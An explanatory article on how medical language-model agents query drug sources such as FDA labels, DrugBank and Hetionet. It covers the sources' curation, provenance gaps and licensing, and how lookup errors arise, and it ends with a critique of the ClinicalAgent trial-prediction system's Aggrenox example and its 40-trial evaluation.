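# How medical language-model agents use DrugBank, Hetionet and other drug data, and how reliable the retrieved facts are

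## Medical agents and the drug data they consult

A medical language-model agent is a program that uses a language model and outside sources to answer questions about patients, diseases and drugs. For drug questions, those sources are mostly databases: official drug labels, curated references such as DrugBank, and large networks of linked biomedical facts such as Hetionet. The agent looks up facts in these sources and uses them to answer a question or recommend a treatment. How much a doctor can rely on the result depends as much on the database as on the model.

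A doctor might ask a medical agent whether a patient with myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles, can take ciprofloxacin, a common antibiotic in the fluoroquinolone class. The patient should avoid the drug because it can make the weakness worse, but the details are more complicated, and a database lookup can get them wrong.

### The facts in question

An indication is a condition for which a regulator has approved a drug or medical practice accepts its use. Ciprofloxacin's indications include plague, inhalational anthrax and urinary tract infections. A contraindication is a condition in which a drug should not be used because the expected harm outweighs the benefit. A drug–drug interaction occurs when one drug changes another's effect or level. Ciprofloxacin inhibits a liver enzyme that breaks down the muscle relaxant tizanidine, so tizanidine builds up in the blood. Pfizer's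 *ciprofloxacin injection* label contraindicates the combination because ciprofloxacin strengthens tizanidine's sedative and blood-pressure-lowering effects.

A drug label here means the prescribing information that a manufacturer writes and a regulator approves, such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States. US labels follow a fixed order, including indications (section 1), contraindications (section 4), warnings and precautions (section 5), and drug interactions (section 7). The most serious risks also appear in a boxed warning at the top.

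Section 4 (contraindications) of the FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for intravenous ciprofloxacin, revised in March 2022, lists only allergy to ciprofloxacin or related drugs and use with tizanidine. Myasthenia gravis appears instead in the boxed warning and in section 5.5, which has the instruction to "avoid" the drug in patients with a known history of the disease. Section 5.5 also reports deaths and patients needing a ventilator after the drug went on sale. Bayer's (2026) label for the tablets has the same boxed warning.

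So the regulator treats this as a serious warning, not a formal contraindication. But *LABEL* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026), a study of how well texts and language models cover drug safety, uses this pair to illustrate what a contraindication is and states that the drug "must not be given" to such patients. The difference usually hardly matters, because the doctor can choose another antibiotic. It could matter for a patient exposed to plague, since the doctor may have to weigh one danger against another, which "avoid" allows but "must not" rules out.

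The example is fairly typical. Rayeed and colleagues had four people read sentences that mention a drug together with one of its recorded contraindications. Between 82% and 83% of those sentences were warnings or precautions, and 10% to 11% were outright prohibitions.

### Models, agents and lookups

A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to predict what comes next. Training adjusts numbers called weights, which come to store much of the text's content. A model that answers from its weights alone is said to answer from memory, or "closed book".

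An agent is a language model that plans steps, calls outside tools and uses their results before it answers. In *Agentic AI in medicine*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) reviewed 557 studies of such systems. They write that the model supplies language and reasoning, and the agent organises these into a workflow with a goal, in which it splits up the task, fetches information, runs other programs and revises its work based on the results. They judged each system by what it did, whether or not its makers called it an agent.

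The agent uses outside programs through tool calls, which are structured requests from the model. A request might contain the name of a lookup function and the word "ciprofloxacin". Software runs the request against the database and adds the result to the model's prompt, the text the model works from. The model has no other access to the database.

Putting retrieved text or records into the prompt in this way is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *Federated Knowledge Retrieval Elevates Large Language Model Performance on Biomedical Benchmarks* describes a typical two-phase version. Software first picks out the drugs, diseases or genes in the question and queries a database for facts about them. It then adds those facts to the question and passes both to the model. A simple RAG system runs this sequence once, the same way each time, while an agent can choose which database to query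 and can query again if the first result looks wrong.

### Why memory is a poor source

Medical agents need to look facts up partly because medical knowledge changes. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) collected 512 medical questions on which a later systematic review (a study that pools the research on one question) had reached a different verdict from an earlier one. They asked eight models, with no documents to consult, whether the evidence supported each claim, refuted it or left it open. The models gave the outdated verdict 32% to 41% of the time. Random guessing among the three verdicts would do so a third of the time, so these rates alone are weak evidence that models favor outdated findings. Stronger evidence is that six of the eight models matched the old verdicts better than the current ones, though for one of them the difference was tiny. A likely reason is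 that older findings have had longer to spread across the web. In the one training collection that Vladika and colleagues could search, older reviews appeared more often than recent ones.

Models also recall a drug's indications better than its contraindications. Rayeed and colleagues gave five sizes of the open model Qwen2.5 questions that each listed a drug and five diseases. Some questions asked which disease the drug treats, and others asked which disease rules out its use. Guessing would score 20%. Accuracy on indications rose from 31.5% for the smallest model to 49.8% for the largest, but accuracy on contraindications stayed between 22% and 27% at every size. Much of the gap is probably because general text says more about what a drug treats than about when to avoid it, but Qwen's training text is not public and nobody has traced the link directly.

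For *Trust but Verify*, Osama, Amjad and colleagues (2026) wrote 103 multiple-choice questions in which the most plausible answer is a drug that regulators have withdrawn, banned or given a boxed warning, such as rofecoxib, a painkiller withdrawn in 2004. All the open models they tested chose such drugs at high rates. However, the instructions told the models to finish by naming the correct option, so they could not decline without disobeying. Drugs with boxed warnings can also remain on sale, as ciprofloxacin does. The result is decent evidence that models do not mention a drug's regulatory status unprompted, but weaker evidence of how often they would recommend a banned drug to a doctor who asked an open question.

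Most of the models in these tests are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the rates may not carry over to current ones. Even with better recall, a model doesn't provide a record of where a fact came from. *Reinventing Clinical Dialogue* (2025) contrasts a model's internal memory with external sources that people can audit. An answer from memory has no document or date attached. Asking the model for a citation is not a safe remedy, since models can invent citations, as *Mechanism-aware and safety-validated AI for drug repurposing* warns. If the agent has looked the fact up, the doctor can check it in section 5.5 of the label.

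### Where the drug data come from

The label is usually the primary source for a drug's approved uses and official warnings. Two public services distribute US labels. openFDA gives programs access to the full text, and DailyMed, a website of the US National Library of Medicine, offers labels for reading and download. Each section of Bayer's file for ciprofloxacin tablets has its own code, so a program can fetch the boxed warning or the contraindications separately. A drug that several companies sell has several labels, and each label can change over time. Bayer's file, for example, is version 32. Rayeed and colleagues searched openFDA for 574 drugs and found labels for only 472.

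Curated databases turn such documents into searchable entries. DrugBank, from the University of Alberta, covers drugs with their targets and interactions. DrugCentral records approved indications and contraindications. Its ciprofloxacin page also reproduces patient information from a label, including the warning about myasthenia gravis. Both databases are largely aggregators, meaning they collect facts from other sources.

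Side-effect databases record harms that patients may experience after taking a drug. SIDER lists adverse reactions extracted from package inserts. The FDA's Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) holds reports from patients, health workers and companies about harm they suspect a drug of causing. A report does not establish that the drug caused the harm. FAERS also has no count of the people who took the drug without trouble, so it cannot be used to calculate how often a side effect occurs. Either source would record muscle weakness after ciprofloxacin as something that happened to a patient on the drug, whereas the myasthenia gravis in the example is a condition the patient already had.

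Integrated knowledge graphs combine many databases. Their nodes are things such as drugs, diseases and genes, and each edge records one relation between two nodes. An edge is also called a triple because it has three parts, as in (ciprofloxacin, *contraindicated in*, myasthenia gravis). Himmelstein's *Systematic integration of biomedical knowledge prioritizes drugs for repurposing* lists the 24 types of edge in one such graph, Hetionet (also spelled "HetioNet"). They include *treats*, *palliates* (relieves symptoms without curing) and *causes* a side effect, but none means "contraindicated in". PrimeKG, a larger graph, has 30,675 contraindication edges and 9,388 indication edges. An agent could therefore find a direct answer to the ciprofloxacin question in PrimeKG, if the edge is there, but not in Hetionet.

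| Source | One record | Where the records come from |
|---|---|---|
| openFDA, DailyMed | The label of one product | Manufacturers, with FDA approval for prescription drugs |
| DrugBank | An entry for one drug | Regulators, drug-name lists, published research, expert authors |
| DrugCentral | A drug with its uses and contraindications | Regulatory records, including labels |
| SIDER | A drug paired with a side effect | Package inserts |
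| FAERS | A report of suspected harm | Patients, health workers, companies |
| Hetionet | An edge | 29 public resources, including DrugBank, DrugCentral and SIDER |
| PrimeKG | An edge | 20 resources; DrugCentral for all drug–disease edges |

Much of this data comes from the same documents. A contraindication in PrimeKG comes from DrugCentral, which took it from a regulatory record. An agent that finds the same fact in the label, DrugCentral and PrimeKG may therefore appear to have three independent sources when it has one, and their agreement shows only that the fact was copied correctly. FAERS is somewhat more independent because its reports do not derive from labels, but labels can draw on evidence of harm that emerges after a drug goes on sale, as the ciprofloxacin warning does.

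### Four places where an answer can go wrong

A drug fact goes through four steps before it affects a patient: it is recorded in the database, the agent looks it up, the model interprets the result, and the clinician uses the answer. If each step were correct 95% of the time, independently of the others, all four would be correct about 81% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). This is only a rough guide to how small error rates add up, because real steps are not independent and a careful clinician may catch an earlier mistake.

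The record itself may be wrong, missing or out of date. Even a true record may have too little detail or too much. A bare *contraindicated in* edge doesn't show whether a drug should be avoided or must not be used. Rayeed and colleagues note that PrimeKG often records a specific subtype, such as "adult-onset myasthenia gravis", where ordinary text has just "myasthenia gravis".

An agent can get a bad result from a correct record if the lookup goes wrong. For example, an agent that requests only section 4 of the intravenous ciprofloxacin label sees allergy and tizanidine use listed as contraindications. It could wrongly conclude that myasthenia gravis is no obstacle, because that warning is in another section. Name matching, which links a drug or disease name to the right entry, can also fail. Rayeed and colleagues found that a search for tretinoin can return the label of a product that combines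 it with clindamycin, an antibiotic. That label includes a colitis warning that applies to the clindamycin.

After retrieving information, the model has to use it correctly. Osama and colleagues show an exchange in which GPT-5.3, with web search switched on, found and mentioned that rofecoxib had been withdrawn, but still chose it as the answer. This single exchange, over a multiple-choice question, shows that the failure can happen, but not how often. Rayeed and colleagues gave excerpts from FDA labels to three weaker models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. On the 135 contraindication questions where the label named the right condition, the models answered 55.8% correctly and got the rest wrong or left them unanswered. With excerpts from Wikipedia and research abstracts, they answered 40.0% correctly.

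Even when an agent does its lookup properly, the clinician who reads the answer can misinterpret it. A doctor may take "not listed as a contraindication" for permission, or may read "contraindicated" and rule out ciprofloxacin for a plague patient who has few other options. There is little evidence on this last step. Osama and colleagues cite OpenAI figures according to which two-thirds of US physicians used AI tools for clinical tasks in 2024, up from 38% a year earlier, but these figures don't measure harm. The two injuries they describe involve patients who acted on a chatbot's answer themselves. One developed bromide poisoning, and the other, a kidney-transplant recipient in Hyderabad, stopped taking antibiotics and lost the transplanted organ. Fan and colleagues found that most studies of agents rely on public benchmarks, simulations, old patient data or small expert panels, and that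 few measure how clinical work changes when doctors have the agent's answer.

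## How entries in DrugBank and links in Hetionet are made

DrugBank's staff curators read drug labels and papers and keep revising the entries. A research project built Hetionet by using software to merge 29 existing datasets, and published the result in 2017. An agent gets a similar short statement about a drug from either source, and can't tell from the statement alone whether a pharmacist wrote it last month or a statistical test produced it about ten years ago.

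### Who writes a DrugBank entry

The University of Alberta runs DrugBank jointly with a company, OMx Personal Health Analytics. OMx sells commercial versions of the database, and that income and Canadian public grants pay for the open version. Knox, Wilson and colleagues (2024), who make DrugBank, describe their own curation process in *DrugBank 6.0*.

DrugBank's curators are bioinformaticians, pharmacists and people with degrees in pharmacology or biochemistry. New curators train for about two months. They first study DrugBank's data and software, then take on small projects under a senior curator, and finally work independently. They follow written procedures for hundreds of separate tasks, including how to format each type of information. A senior curator reviews everything that is entered, and the software records who made each change so that a reported error can be traced to that person.

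Curators build DrugBank entries mainly from drug labels. They check daily for new approvals and label changes, including changes to indications and contraindications, in the United States, Canada and the European Union. They also track safety-related label changes, such as new boxed warnings, but only for the United States. Since 2018, DrugBank has added products from eight more countries, including Italy and Indonesia, and these products now make up about 40% of its 570,091 products. Curators also use language-processing programs to scan research abstracts for possible links between drugs and proteins, then decide which links to accept.

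Each drug in DrugBank has one entry, called a "DrugCard", with more than 200 fields. About half cover the drug and its chemistry, and the rest cover the proteins it acts on. Many fields are empty. DrugBank has no well-defined or confirmed action on a target for 1,706 approved drugs.

The interaction records matter most for a treatment decision. Each one lists a "subject" drug, which causes the change, and an "affected" drug. It has one of 12 types, nearly all of which have a direction (increase or decrease). It also includes an evidence level, a severity grade, a description and management advice. For the pair on the ciprofloxacin label, ciprofloxacin would be the subject and tizanidine the affected drug, with an increase in tizanidine's blood level.

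Two of these fields, evidence level and severity, are coarse. The evidence level is 1 if the information comes from a product monograph (the manufacturer's official drug document) and 2 if it comes from another credible source with laboratory or clinical evidence, so a test-tube result and a trial in patients can get the same code. Severity has three grades, and the highest, "major", means that a clinician should consider extra monitoring or a change of treatment. DrugBank gives this grade to the antibiotic clarithromycin with the blood thinner warfarin. It has no higher grade for ciprofloxacin with tizanidine, a combination the label forbids. An agent that reads only the grade could therefore treat a forbidden combination as one that only needs monitoring.

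The procedures sound sensible, but Knox and colleagues don't report how many errors still get through. They say that their tracking of data sources still needs work. Their paper also contains slips. For example, in the abstract they report that investigational drugs rose from 3,394 to 6,231, a "38% increase", but that percentage is correct only with the starting figure of 4,501 in the table of totals.

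### Where 1.4 million interactions come from

The number of interactions in DrugBank has grown more than a hundredfold in about ten years. *Evaluating drug-drug interaction information in NDF-RT and DrugBank* counted 12,128 in version 4.0, downloaded in July 2014. Version 5.0, introduced by Wishart, Feunang and colleagues (2017) in *DrugBank 5.0*, had 365,984. Version 6.0 has 1,413,413.

Curators can't have written all of these interactions one at a time. The last two versions are about six years apart and differ by 1,047,429 interactions, or nearly 480 a day including weekends.

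Knox and colleagues explain part of the growth. Curators can now record an interaction between two categories of drug, or between one drug and a category, and the software creates an interaction for every matching pair. A rule linking a category of 40 drugs to a category of 50 would produce 2,000 interactions if no drug belonged to both. At the time of the paper, 151 therapeutic categories generated interactions this way. If curators have also written a record for a specific pair, it overrides the rule.

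Some interactions in DrugBank are stated, meaning that a label or a paper names both drugs, and others are derived from a rule. Knox and colleagues don't report how many are of each kind. Rules probably produced most of the recent growth, but this is inferred from the arithmetic. If the rules were as new in version 6.0 as the paper implies, they can't explain the earlier thirtyfold increase between versions 4.0 and 5.0.

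A derived interaction can be well founded. A drug's label may warn against a whole class, such as every strong inhibitor of some liver enzyme, and the rule then only applies that warning to each drug in the class. But if a drug is in the wrong category, a rule could create a false interaction between it and every drug the rule pairs with that category. In 2020 and 2021 the curators reviewed roughly 1,200 links between drugs and therapeutic categories and replaced 901 of them. They may well have picked links they already suspected, so that rate shouldn't be applied to the whole database.

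Definitions cause similar problems. Drugs with a narrow therapeutic index have only a small gap between a useful dose and a toxic one, so interactions involving them are especially dangerous. Outside sources suggested 425 candidates, but only 254 met the definition the curators chose.

DrugBank 6.0 lists an average of almost 240 interactions for each of its 11,891 drugs. An agent that retrieves the whole list for a patient on six medicines needs the evidence level and the references to sort through so many. If the reference attached to an interaction doesn't mention both drugs, the interaction probably comes from a rule.

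### DrugBank and Wikipedia

DrugBank has used content from Wikipedia, and Wikipedia often links to DrugBank. Stephen Harrison wrote about this kind of circular sourcing in *Slate* in 2019. For example, someone could add an unsourced claim about a drug to Wikipedia, DrugBank could copy it, and another Wikipedia editor might later cite DrugBank as the source. An agent that compares the two sites would then find that they agree, even though nobody has checked the claim against a label or a study.

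It is unclear how often this has happened. The interaction records are probably less exposed than the free-text descriptions, since Knox and colleagues say that interactions come mainly from prescribing information, and the rest come from journal articles, clinical guidelines and other reputable sources. A reader can check any single claim by opening the reference behind it. If DrugBank cites Wikipedia for the claim and Wikipedia cites DrugBank, there is no primary source.

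### Releases, licences and access for agents

It is hard to tell which version of DrugBank an agent is using. The 2024 paper calls the database version 6.0, but DrugBank (2025) numbered its download of January 3, 2025 as 5.1.13. A system that reports using "DrugBank 5.1" may therefore hold newer data than the 6.0 paper describes, so the release date is a better guide to the data's age than the version number. Third-party descriptions can be even more out of date. Smithery's *drugbank database*, an add-on that tells agents how to work with DrugBank, still describes a database of about 9,591 entries. Scripps AI Enablement's *DrugBank MCP Server* describes an unofficial program that searches a local copy of DrugBank containing 17,430 drugs, which stays unchanged until someone replaces it.

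DrugBank's licensing limits what an agent may do with its data. The drug names, identifiers and chemical structures are in the public domain, so anyone can use them for name matching. The full download, which includes interactions and targets, is under a Creative Commons licence for non-commercial use. Academics have to apply for it, and DrugBank asks them to fill in a survey each year to keep their access.

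DrugBank's *Terms of Use* are stricter. They allow free use only for non-clinical research and education, and forbid any application whose failure could lead to death or injury. They also forbid using the data to build another database of drug information, and disclaim any warranty of accuracy. DrugBank's plain-language summary is "Research, not medicine". A hospital therefore needs a commercial agreement to run a treatment-recommending agent on DrugBank. The terms also forbid benchmarking, which may deter outsiders from measuring the database's accuracy.

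Customers with a paid account can now connect ChatGPT and Claude to DrugBank through connectors described in a privacy notice that took effect on April 13, 2026 (DrugBank, 2026). The connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI models to outside data. *DrugBank GraphQL API and MCP Server for Biomedical Data Integration*, a product page from the European software research programme ITEA, describes DrugBank's interface for agents, which covers drugs, proteins, diseases, companies and clinical trials. The interface was in limited release in March 2026, with general availability planned for the third quarter.

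Drug–drug interactions are not on that list, so an agent with this interface might be unable to check whether ciprofloxacin interacts with tizanidine, even though the database it connects to contains 1.4 million interactions. Other routes do include them. Corti's *Look up detailed drug information, medication profiles, and drug-drug interactions from DrugBank* describes a connector that uses a DrugBank-issued key to retrieve interaction records for clinical agents. An agent that "uses DrugBank" may therefore have access to interactions or not, depending on which product it uses.

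### Assembling Hetionet

Himmelstein and colleagues built Hetionet to predict new uses for existing drugs, and for this they wanted as many kinds of biological link as possible in one graph. They chose the nodes from standard vocabularies, translated the identifiers from 29 resources into those vocabularies, and then added the edges. The finished graph has 47,031 nodes of 11 types and 2,250,197 edges of 24 types.

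Most of Hetionet is about genes. The largest group of edges, with 559,504, links genes to biological processes. Only about 9% of all edges involve a drug, and about 70% of those record side effects. The *treats* edges, which a doctor would care about most, number 755, or roughly one in 3,000 of all edges.

Hetionet lost some detail when data from different sources were combined. Himmelstein and colleagues had the most difficulty with chemical names, so they matched compounds by how the atoms connect and ignored smaller differences. This method treats the antidepressants citalopram and escitalopram as the same substance, because escitalopram is one of the two mirror-image forms that make up citalopram. The team also merged disease subtypes into their parent disease. A fact about primary progressive multiple sclerosis became a fact about multiple sclerosis in general, though a drug that helps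 with one form of a disease may do nothing for another.

The Hetionet team also reviewed the licences of 31 resources, including two that it dropped before release. Nine had no licence, which by default forbids reuse, and another explicitly forbade redistribution. The team asked for permission and received clear permission from two. It went ahead with the release, partly on the grounds that US copyright doesn't cover bare facts, and attached each source's licence to the nodes and edges it had supplied. The side-effect data, for example, are for non-commercial use only. The JSON and Neo4j versions of Hetionet include this licence information and the source of each edge, so Himmelstein and colleagues recommend them over the plain tables. A developer who loads the tables into an agent loses much of the provenance.

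### What different edges rest on

All edges look alike to an agent, as two names with a verb between them. The evidence behind the verb varies a lot.

| Edge | Number | How the team got it | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug *treats* disease | 755 | A physician's review of four catalogues | The drug acts on the disease process |
| Drug *palliates* disease | 390 | The same review | The drug relieves a significant symptom |
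| Drug *causes* side effect | 138,944 | SIDER's program, which reads labels | The program found the effect in a label |
| Drug *binds* gene | 11,571 | DrugBank, DrugCentral and BindingDB | The drug binds the gene's protein, with unknown effect |
| Disease *presents* symptom | 3,357 | A statistical test on article topics | Articles cover the two together unusually often |
| Disease *resembles* disease | 543 | The same kind of test | The same |

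Hetionet's *treats* and *palliates* edges come from PharmacotherapyDB, a catalogue that Himmelstein and colleagues made for this purpose. They started from four published lists of indications. One came from people reading drug labels, another from medicines and problems that clinicians had linked in patients' records, and the other two combined several sources. They matched the entries to Hetionet's drugs and diseases, which gave 1,388 candidate pairs.

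Many of the candidates only relieved symptoms, so the team recruited two practising physicians to sort them. After a pilot on 50 pairs, the team settled on three classes: disease-modifying, symptomatic and not an indication. A disease-modifying drug changes the biology of the disease, while a symptomatic drug treats a significant symptom.

The two physicians worked independently and agreed on 68% of the 1,388 pairs, disagreeing on 444. The usual way to correct for chance agreement is Cohen's kappa, κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The physicians' kappa was 0.499, which implies that they would have agreed on about 36% of the pairs by chance. Researchers usually call a value like this moderate, but it is low for something the project then used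 as its gold standard.

A third physician reviewed all 1,388 pairs, documented his method in detail, and made the final decisions. He classified 755 pairs as disease-modifying and 390 as symptomatic. He judged that the remaining 243, about 18% of the pairs the published lists had given as indications, were not indications.

Some of the disagreement was about definitions. The first two physicians had doubts about calling steroids disease-modifying for autoimmune diseases. The team kept them in that class because its definition was based on biology, not clinical practice. Himmelstein and colleagues accept that doctors may now consider some of these drugs too risky to use for changing the long-term course of the disease. So a *treats* edge doesn't mean that a regulator has approved the use or that a doctor should prescribe the drug. If an agent recommends a drug because of a *treats* edge, it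 is adding a judgment that the physician didn't make.

One of the four lists also drew partly on Wikipedia, so an unsourced claim there could have become a candidate for Hetionet. The third physician would still have had to accept it.

PharmacotherapyDB also has gaps. It has no record of bupropion for nicotine dependence, although the FDA approved the drug, originally an antidepressant, for smoking cessation in 1997. It lists varenicline as disease-modifying and nicotine itself as symptomatic. An agent that searches for drugs with a *treats* edge to nicotine dependence will therefore find varenicline. It will find nicotine replacement only if it also searches for *palliates* edges, and it won't find bupropion with either search.

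Hetionet's side-effect edges are text-mined and come from SIDER version 4.1. They cover 1,071 drugs with an average of about 130 side effects each, so a drug's list is bound to mix serious harms with trivial ones.

Programs that read labels can also misclassify the conditions named there. For example, the ciprofloxacin label mentions myasthenia gravis because the drug makes the disease worse in people who already have it, but a program could record it as something that ciprofloxacin causes. This error is hypothetical, and SIDER may well avoid it, but an agent couldn't detect it from the edge alone.

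Hetionet's links between diseases and the symptoms they *present* come from statistics on article topics, not from a curator or program reading text to establish each link. Human indexers at MEDLINE, a large index of medical articles, tag each article with its topics. Himmelstein and colleagues took the 363,928 articles tagged with a disease as a main topic and also with a symptom, and looked for pairs that occurred together more often than chance would predict.

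They used Fisher's exact test. Suppose that d of the N articles cover the disease, s cover the symptom, and x cover both. If the topics had nothing to do with each other, the expected overlap would be d × s / N. The test gives the probability of an overlap of x or more:

p = Σ C(d, k) × C(N − d, s − k) / C(N, s), summed over k from x upward,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If p came out below 0.005, the pair got an edge.

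That test is easy to pass when there are this many articles. If a disease has 1,000 articles and a symptom has 2,000, the overlap expected by chance is 5.5 articles, and an overlap of 13 is enough to pass. The graph would then link the disease to the symptom based on 1.3% of the articles about the disease.

Testing 137 diseases against 438 symptoms gives 60,006 possible pairs, and at a threshold of 0.005, up to 300 of them could pass by chance. That would be 9% of the 3,357 edges. The true figure is probably lower because the test is conservative when counts are small.

 

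A disease and a symptom can appear in the same articles for several reasons. The disease may cause the symptom, the drugs that patients take for the disease may cause it, or the articles may discuss the symptom only to explain how doctors can tell two illnesses apart. The verb *presents* covers all of these cases. *Resembles* is even less specific when it links two diseases. It means only that articles often cover both, which can happen when two different diseases tend to affect the same patients. Between two drugs, *resembles* means that their chemical structures are similar.

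Another 39,858 edges record that a drug raises or lowers the activity of a gene. They come from laboratory data in LINCS L1000, a project that measured 978 genes directly and estimated thousands of others. Himmelstein and colleagues tested the estimates on experiments in which scientists had turned one gene up or down. Overall, the estimate for that gene moved in the right direction barely more often than chance, but among the estimates that showed a significant change, 22 of 29 did. The team then kept only the most significant results, which should have helped, but these edges are still much weaker evidence than a binding measurement.

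### What Hetionet leaves out

Hetionet's 1,552 drugs are all small molecules that had been approved and had a documented chemical structure, which was needed to match drugs across databases. This excludes biologics, which are medicines made with living cells, such as antibodies and vaccines. For example, adalimumab, an antibody widely prescribed for rheumatoid arthritis, is not in the graph. In DrugBank 6.0, biologics and similar products make up 1,601 of about 4,350 approved drugs, or 37%.

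The 137 diseases in Hetionet are mostly ones studied in large genome-wide surveys, plus a selection of cancers. PharmacotherapyDB covers only 97 diseases and 601 drugs, so at least 40 of Hetionet's diseases and 951 of its drugs have neither a *treats* nor a *palliates* edge. The edges are also unevenly distributed across diseases, with 68 *treats* edges for hypertension alone.

Hetionet has no edges for contraindications or drug–drug interactions, and nowhere to record a dose. For ciprofloxacin and tizanidine, an agent could at most find that both drugs bind the same liver enzyme. The *binds* edge doesn't distinguish a drug that blocks an enzyme from one that the enzyme breaks down, so the agent couldn't tell from these links whether either drug builds up, or which one.

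When Himmelstein and colleagues used Hetionet to score drugs for epilepsy by the paths connecting them to the disease, 15 of the top 100 were drugs that can cause seizures. They had expected some mistakes of this kind because *binds* covers both drugs that activate a protein and drugs that block it.

### An old copy of DrugBank

Hetionet's list of drugs comes from DrugBank 4.2, which came out between the 4.0 release in 2014 and the 5.0 paper in November 2017. DrugBank's curators have kept updating their entries every day, but none of those updates reach Hetionet.

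Hetionet can't contain the 919 newly approved drugs and drug salts that DrugBank added between its 5.0 and 6.0 papers, apart from new salts of old drugs. An agent that searches Hetionet for nirmatrelvir, the COVID-19 antiviral that regulators first authorised in 2021, will get an empty result. It would also get an empty result for the side effects of an older drug that SIDER didn't cover, and neither result means that the drug is safe.

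Withdrawals are harder to notice, because a search still returns the drug. Any drug that has left the market since Hetionet was built still has its *treats* edges there, with nothing to show that it is no longer sold. DrugBank's count of withdrawn drugs rose from 209 to 317 between versions 5.0 and 6.0, though some of that increase may come from its wider coverage of countries.

All of this becomes a flaw when an agent uses Hetionet to answer a question about a patient today, although it wasn't one in a graph meant for drug-repurposing research in 2017. The project's online manuscript, which Himmelstein and colleagues regenerated in January 2023, still describes version 1.0. Any copy of that version holds data from 2017 or earlier, regardless of its download date.

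## How an agent turns a question into a database lookup

An agent has to turn a doctor's question, asked in ordinary language, into a request in the fixed format a database needs. It splits the question into parts, chooses a tool for each part, fills in the tool's parameters (its inputs) and matches the drug and disease names to the database's entries. Software then runs the request and puts the result in the model's prompt. A mistake at any of these steps can give the model an accurate record that answers a different question.

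### The steps in a simple agent

ClinicalAgent, an early system with few parts, uses OpenAI's GPT-4 to predict whether a clinical trial will succeed (Yue, Chen and colleagues, *Clinical Agent*, 2024). Each of its "agents" is GPT-4 with different instructions. A planning agent splits the question into simpler ones and gives them to three specialists, one each for enrollment (whether the trial can recruit enough patients), safety and efficacy (whether the drug works). A reasoning agent then combines their answers into a prediction.

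The efficacy agent has one function for each database. `retrieval_drugbank` takes the name of a drug and returns information about it from DrugBank. `retrieval_hetionet` takes the names of a drug and a disease and returns a path that connects them in Hetionet. GPT-4 never sees the code. It sees a short description of each function and its inputs, picks one, and writes a request like this:

```
{"name": "retrieval_hetionet",
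 "arguments": {"drug_name": "dipyridamole", "disease_name": "stroke"}}
```

The inputs are free text, so GPT-4 can enter a brand name, a misspelling or a whole phrase. Yue and colleagues write that the efficacy agent identifies drugs by SMILES, a notation for chemical structure, which would avoid many naming problems. However, their published function accepts only a name. The DrugBank function also accepts only one drug at a time. To find out whether ciprofloxacin interacts with tizanidine, GPT-4 would have to fetch everything the function returns on ciprofloxacin and look for tizanidine in it.

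Larger toolkits add another difficulty because similar tools can have different names for the same input. skills.sh's *tooluniverse pharmacovigilance*, a set of instructions for agents that check drug safety, lists common mistakes. One FAERS tool needs the input `drug_name` and fails with `drug`, and an openFDA tool needs `search` and fails with `drug_name`. These mistakes waste time, but the agent can usually see that the call failed and try again. A correctly formatted request for the wrong drug is more dangerous because it doesn't produce an error.

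### The Aggrenox case

Yue and colleagues work through one prediction. The user enters the drug "Aggrenox capsule", the disease "cerebrovascular accident" (a stroke) and the rules for which patients can join the trial. Aggrenox combines aspirin with dipyridamole, which both make blood clots less likely.

The enrollment agent runs a separate prediction model, which puts the chance of failing to recruit enough patients at 0.36. The efficacy agent calls DrugBank and Hetionet and finds that the drug suits patients who have had a stroke. The safety agent checks tables of past trial results and reports a "historical failure rate" of 1.0 for Aggrenox. The reasoning agent combines these results and puts the trial's chance of success at 0.0. The trial did fail.

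The reasoning behind it was poor, though. The "failure rate" doesn't measure safety. ClinicalAgent's table scores each past trial of a drug as 1 for success or 0 for failure and takes the mean:

failure rate = 1 − (successful trials / all recorded trials)

A drug can fail a trial because it harms patients or because it doesn't work well enough. A failure rate of 1.0 means only that every recorded trial failed, whether there was one or twenty. Yue and colleagues don't report how many trials this rate was based on, or whether they had removed the trial in question from the table. The reasoning agent nevertheless treated the rate as a safety concern, and suggested that the patients' high blood pressure and diabetes might have led to interactions or side effects.

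*The Japanese Aggrenox (Extended-Release Dipyridamole plus Aspirin) Stroke Prevention versus Aspirin Programme* (2011) enrolled 1,294 patients and compared Aggrenox with low-dose aspirin. Another ischemic stroke (one caused by a blocked vessel) occurred in 6.9% of the Aggrenox group and 5.0% of the aspirin group. The hazard ratio was 1.47 (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 2.31), meaning a 47% higher rate of stroke on Aggrenox. The trial therefore couldn't show that Aggrenox was at least about as good as aspirin. Major bleeding was similar in the two groups, and 4 patients died on Aggrenox compared with 10 on aspirin. ClinicalAgent had judged efficacy favorably and identified safety as the problem, but the trial failed on efficacy rather than safety.

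Aspirin plus dipyridamole had beaten aspirin alone in two earlier trials described in *Dual Antiplatelet Therapy for the Acute Management and Long-term Secondary Prevention*, a review of stroke prevention. The combination reduced repeat strokes by 23% in the ESPS-2 trial and vascular events by 20% in ESPRIT. ClinicalAgent's table may have left these trials out, or listed them under "aspirin and dipyridamole", where a search for "Aggrenox capsule" wouldn't find them.

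The databases couldn't have settled the question anyway. According to the trial's registry entry, *JASAP*, the comparison was with 81 mg of aspirin a day. The user entered a drug, a disease and patient criteria, but there was no field for the comparison treatment. DrugBank and Hetionet could help show that Aggrenox could plausibly prevent strokes, but the trial tested whether it prevented them as effectively as aspirin, which is one of its ingredients.

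The published example shows that the efficacy agent called the two databases but doesn't show what they returned, so their contribution is also unclear. GPT-4 could have written the same short account of Aggrenox from memory.

### What the 40 test trials show

Yue and colleagues tested ClinicalAgent on 40 trials, and kept the number low because calls to GPT-4 were expensive.

| Method | Correct out of 40 | Accuracy |
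|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone | 21 | 0.525 |
| Decision trees trained on past trials | 25 | 0.625 |
| GPT-4 alone | 26 | 0.65 |
| ClinicalAgent | 28 | 0.70 |
| ClinicalAgent without worked examples in its prompt | 30 | 0.75 |
| HAtten, a neural network trained on past trials | 30 | 0.75 |

ClinicalAgent got two more trials right than GPT-4 alone and two fewer than the trained network. With 40 trials, its true accuracy could be from about 55% to 82%, so these differences could easily be due to chance. The decision trees' scores imply that they gave the same answer for all 40 trials and were right on 62.5% of them.

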